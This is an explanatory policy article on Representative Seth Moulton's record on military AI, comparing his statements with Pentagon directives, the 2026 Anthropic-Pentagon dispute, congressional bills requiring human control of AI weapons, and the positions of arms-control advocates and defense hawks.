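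AI affects nuclear weapons most directly when it is involved in the decision to launch. When GBH's interviewer asked Moulton why AI could be dangerous where nuclear weapons are concerned, he talked about Patriot and killer robots instead, although he was then the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees nuclear forces. In July 2023, Ed Markey, the Massachusetts senator Moulton later ran against, filed amendments to the yearly defense bill to keep AI away from the launch decision, according to MassLive. Markey also warned in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* that leaders may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch.

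The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for these decisions. Neither Russia nor China had made a similar declaration by March 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024), though China has since reached its understanding with Washington.

### What Moulton made of Pentagon policy

Four months after the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, Moulton told Berg and Chatterjee that he did not think the department had "done much of anything" about the potential threats from military AI. He also told GBH that it had done "almost nothing" since his task force's report in 2020.

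Taken literally, Moulton's claim was wrong. The Pentagon had revised the directive and adopted both ethical principles for AI and a strategy for applying them. In February 2023, the United States also launched a political declaration on military AI, which *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) discusses. By March 2024, 52 countries had endorsed it. Moulton had a stronger case about international rules, because he wanted a treaty and the declaration is not legally binding.

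He could also fairly have complained that the policies were too abstract. At the House Armed Services Committee's July hearing, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called the ethical principles "40,000-foot guidelines". Wang thought the principles were great but wanted tests to make sure each system followed them.

Moulton did not name Directive 3000.09 in any of these interviews, so any account of his view of it is an inference. Berg and Chatterjee brought up the revision themselves and wrote that he thought it was not enough. MassLive's reporter also mentioned it before describing his call for domestic and international agreements. Moulton may have studied the new version and found it inadequate, or he may not have had it in mind.

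Fox News reported in 2023 that Pentagon officials had no interest in a system that would let AI make military decisions on its own. "I trust that that's America's position," Moulton said, but he did not trust that it was China's or Russia's. The officials may have been sincere, but the directive did not guarantee what they said. It also did not guarantee the "human in the loop" that military officials had repeatedly promised, according to Berg and Chatterjee.

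If Moulton believed that American policy required a person to approve every attack, he was mistaken. He may have meant only that people would decide when and where to use such weapons. In that case he described the policy correctly, but the policy he trusted allows machines to choose whom to kill, which he had called one of his two main concerns.

### Killer robots since 2023

In May 2023, Moulton told Berg and Chatterjee that the United States could already produce killer robots "if we really wanted to". He thought the technology for autonomous drones basically existed and was moving quickly toward swarms, but that a robot that could replace an infantryman was "probably still five or 10 years off".

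The claim about drones was easy to support, since Israel's Harpy could already search for targets while it loitered. The war in Ukraine has since provided a clearer example. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to a *New York Times* report that Schwarz and Dorsey describe in Asia Times. Its operators had programmed it to fly toward the station, and as it approached, an AI system chose the exact target, probably some propane tanks. The drone had much less freedom than one that searches a whole city for targets. If the station counts as the target, the drone might be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The people who sent it are also the obvious ones to hold responsible.

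It is too early to judge Moulton's forecast about infantry. Armed ground robots have become more common on the front line in Ukraine, which is the direction he predicted. But as of 2025, most military robots still depended on human control. A remote-controlled robot that holds a trench has already replaced a soldier in one sense, but a person still decides when it shoots. Infantry also do work besides shooting, such as searching houses, taking prisoners and dealing with frightened civilians.

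## Moulton, arms-control advocates and defense hawks, 2024 to 2026

On March 12, 2026, Moulton signed a letter asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether AI had picked an Iranian girls' school as a target. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) led the letter, and about 120 House Democrats signed it. A strike on the school, in Minab, had reportedly killed at least 175 civilians during the American and Israeli war on Iran. The signers asked whether the military had used the Maven Smart System, software that analyzes intelligence and suggests targets, and whether a human had checked this target.

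In Moulton's known record since 2024, this letter comes closest to his earlier warnings, though one signature among 120 is weak evidence of his priorities. Unlike in the cases he described in 2023, nothing public suggests that the weapon chose its own target. According to the letter, a preliminary American investigation had blamed outdated targeting data. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argued that Maven had relied on old information. By 2016, the school was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. If Baker is right, human approval would have helped only if the person approving the strike had newer information than the software.

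Moulton confronted Hegseth at a hearing on April 29. In a statement from his office that did not mention AI, *Moulton Confronts Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth Over "Incompetence" and Potential War Crimes* (2026), he called Hegseth's "No Quarter" orders "a clear violation of the Geneva Conventions". Giving no quarter means killing enemies who try to surrender. The older Hague rules contain the explicit ban, but the Geneva Conventions also protect fighters who have surrendered, so Moulton's point holds if Hegseth meant the phrase literally.

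These accusations weaken Moulton's strategic argument for a treaty, in which he assumed that the United States would restrain its weapons whatever its rivals did. In the letter he signed, he complained that Hegseth had fired top military lawyers and promised "no stupid rules of engagement". If American restraint depends on who runs the Pentagon, the country may never face the disadvantage Moulton feared. The humanitarian case for a treaty would then be stronger, since the United States would need restraining too, but a government that dislikes such limits is unlikely to negotiate them.

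### The Anthropic dispute

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials gave it until 5:01 p.m. on February 27, 2026 to agree, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They threatened both to blacklist the company and to force it to hand over the technology.

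On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26. An appeals court denied the company a stay on April 8. The Congressional Research Service says that denial undid the injunction.

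Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than Moulton's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. More reliable AI would remove that objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, sounded more interested. The Republic reported that Michael had come to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle while the military gave more autonomy to drone swarms and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals like China. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so "all lawful purposes" would presumably have included them.

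In 2023, Moulton trusted that the United States would not let AI make military decisions on its own. The dispute was an obvious occasion to revisit that view, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute.

### Moulton's votes against the defense bill

Moulton voted twice against the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, in the summer of 2026. After the committee vote in June, he called the budget bloated and said that a yes vote would signal tacit support for Hegseth's leadership and help pay for the war in Iran. He also complained that the bill was presented as an investment in new technology but kept the old, which he called "strategically stupid".

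His office's *Moulton Votes No on NDAA Passage in House Armed Services Committee* (2026) listed five provisions that he had nevertheless secured:

- a report on the cost of the war in Iran
- at least $100 million for a new helicopter engine
- $8 million more for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center in Massachusetts
- the return of Fort Benning's former name, Fort Moore
- quarterly reports on how operations elsewhere affect readiness in the Indo-Pacific

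None of these is about autonomy in weapons. The engine money is also slightly at odds with his complaint about aging equipment, since the Army wants the engine for its Black Hawk and Apache helicopters.

On July 22, he voted against the bill on the House floor for the same reasons. In *Moulton Votes "No" on Final Passage of FY2027 NDAA* (2026), released by his office, he also objected to provisions on medical care for transgender children in military families. He did not mention AI, so neither vote is evidence about his view of the AI provisions. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, voted against the Senate version even though it contained his own amendment on autonomous weapons.

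### Proposals in Congress in 2026

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the most ambitious House proposal, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, on July 17. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reported that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The bill would exempt missile defense.

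Beyer said that no machine should ever be allowed to decide independently to kill a human being. The bill's wording may not achieve that, because "oversight" is only one of the options and could mean watching a weapon that chooses its own targets. *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026) also described the bill as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's existing phrase. The bill could change little if courts or the Pentagon interpret it loosely.

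Its temporary rule that commanders must check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source is more concrete, but the source has to be up to date. In Minab, a check against the same outdated database would have repeated the mistake, while a recent photograph might have exposed it.

Moulton was not one of the three members who introduced the bill. Barrett had also tried to amend the NDAA to stop AI from independently using offensive lethal force, but his amendment did not get a floor vote.

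In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a longer set of rules into its version of the NDAA. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit Kelly's amendment, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The text would write the Pentagon's senior review into law and keep the standard of appropriate human judgment. It would also require the military to design and use weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

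The committee spelled out some of what that phrase would mean in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. These records could help narrow the accountability gap by letting investigators see whether a bad choice of target came from the software, the data or the commander's instructions. However, the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as intended, and the administration wanted to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

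If the Senate text requires continuous supervision, it is stricter than the January 2023 directive, and Deveraux's loitering munitions would not comply because they keep hunting for trucks after losing contact with their operators. They might comply if a built-in radio link that works some of the time is enough. This looser reading is probably closer to what the senators intended, since the Arms Control Association reads the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

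The committee was firmer about nuclear weapons. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, as Ed Markey and several House members had proposed in 2023. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

The House Armed Services Committee's provision would have mattered most for the kind of software Moulton's letter asked about. The January 2023 directive covers weapons, so it largely excludes software that only suggests targets to people. The provision would make the Pentagon write rules for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including which targets to attack and which weapons to use on them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He said that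 ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check each other, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favored oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improved.

Moulton sits on that committee, but his office did not list the provision among his achievements, and there is no sign that he wrote it or campaigned for it.

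Trump's June order to update the directive makes these proposals more important, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy but not a law. So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. The Pentagon must explain any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

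Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier because of the war in Iran, and House Republicans planned to attach a disputed voting bill to the House version. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise between the two chambers. The AI provisions therefore do not appear to have become law, and the final bill may drop or weaken them.

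### The advocates' case and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published detailed proposed rules for autonomous weapons in May 2021. The rules would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and weapons designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, only where there are no civilians, and only for a limited time within a limited area. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

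This would still allow some autonomy, such as a ship shooting down missiles automatically. But Deveraux's munitions would fail on several counts, because a truck is not military by nature and the operators could lose contact with the weapon. A drone that hunts individual soldiers would be illegal even if it never harmed a civilian.

Human Rights Watch wants a similar treaty built around meaningful human control. In its view, this means that operators understand the weapon and the place where they are using it, the weapon is predictable, and there are limits on where and how long it operates. Like the Red Cross, it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its moral and legal objections largely match those of Schwarz and Dorsey, and it also points to the accountability gap.

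Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. The talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Drafts from the expert group share the Red Cross's broad plan of prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called on governments to finish a treaty by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further consultations in New York, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

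The expert group was due to deliver its work to a review conference in November 2026. Its mandate was only to formulate elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be legally binding. Even a successful conference would only have started treaty negotiations, so the 2026 target for a treaty was always optimistic.

Human Rights Watch has suggested leaving the consensus process if it stays blocked. Governments did this for the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines. The United States never joined, but it hardly used such mines for more than two decades afterward, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries outside it. The example became less encouraging in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

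### The hawks' case

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress created in 2018, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its final report in 2021. It thought the United States could use properly tested autonomous weapons lawfully if a human commander authorized them. It doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and expected Russia and China to break any promise they made. But it wanted the United States to state clearly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

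Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people, and so to cause fewer accidental deaths and fights. He called it a moral imperative at least to pursue that hypothesis. Moulton partly agrees, since he expects AI on the battlefield to reduce civilian casualties.

Other hawks care more about numbers and speed. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who leads the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, has supported buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Moulton has also wanted many more pilotless aircraft. Someone can support both these aircraft and the Red Cross's treaty, as long as a human on the ground or in another cockpit picks the targets.

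Hegseth has gone furthest in practice. On September 30, 2026, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and compared cheap drones to the English longbows that beat a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415. Vincent notes that France eventually won the war, which is a fair warning about new weapons that rivals can copy. The new command requires legislation, but the officials planning it wrote in November that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers without legislation. Hegseth wants to replace expensive old equipment with cheap drones, which is close to what Moulton said the defense bill failed to do, and the two men disagree much more about restraint than about technology.

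### How each side answers the other

The hawks' best reply to the advocates is that human control often works badly. People shot down the Tornado in 2003, and people were responsible for the old data behind the Minab strike. Comparing a machine with an ideal soldier makes the machine look worse than it is. Requiring a person to supervise every weapon would also let the enemy stop attacks easily by jamming the radio link. Jamming is a major reason both sides in Ukraine want drones that can finish an attack alone.

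The advocates can answer that Work himself calls his claim about fewer mistakes a hypothesis. A weapon may do well in trials and badly against an enemy who disguises trucks as ambulances. Hundreds of drones may repeat the same error before anyone notices, doing more harm than one confused soldier could. On cheating, they can give Moulton's answer that the Geneva Conventions have helped despite violations.

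That answer is strongest for weapons that target people. An army that gives up autonomous drones for hunting individual soldiers can still use drones with human operators, so it loses only part of that capability. The hawks are more convincing about weapons that attack ships, tanks and aircraft at long range, where jamming is likely and civilians may be few. The Red Cross would allow some of those weapons, but its demand for human supervision could still rule out the ones that matter most in a war with China.

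The table compares these positions with Moulton's public statements. The advocates are Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. The hawks' column mostly reflects the views of the commission and Work, since Hegseth accepts fewer limits than they do.

| Question | Moulton | Advocates | Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or regulate? | Wants international rules like the Geneva Conventions; no known call for a total ban | Ban autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable; regulate the rest | No ban; rely on testing, national policy and existing law |
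| Must a human approve each attack? | Unstated; he objects to AI that kills without a human decision but has not said when the decision must come | Not always, but a human must keep meaningful control | No; a commander can authorize the weapon in advance |
| Who is accountable? | Unstated | Possibly nobody, which is a reason for a ban | The commanders and operators who use the weapon |
| How to prevent escalation? | Unstated for machines reacting to each other; he wants rules against an "unintended atrocity" | Limit the weapons by treaty | Talk to rivals and keep humans in charge of nuclear launches |
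| What if rivals cheat? | Expects a treaty to help despite violations; no known plan for inspections | Rely on stigma and pressure, even on countries that do not join | Expect cheating and keep the weapons |
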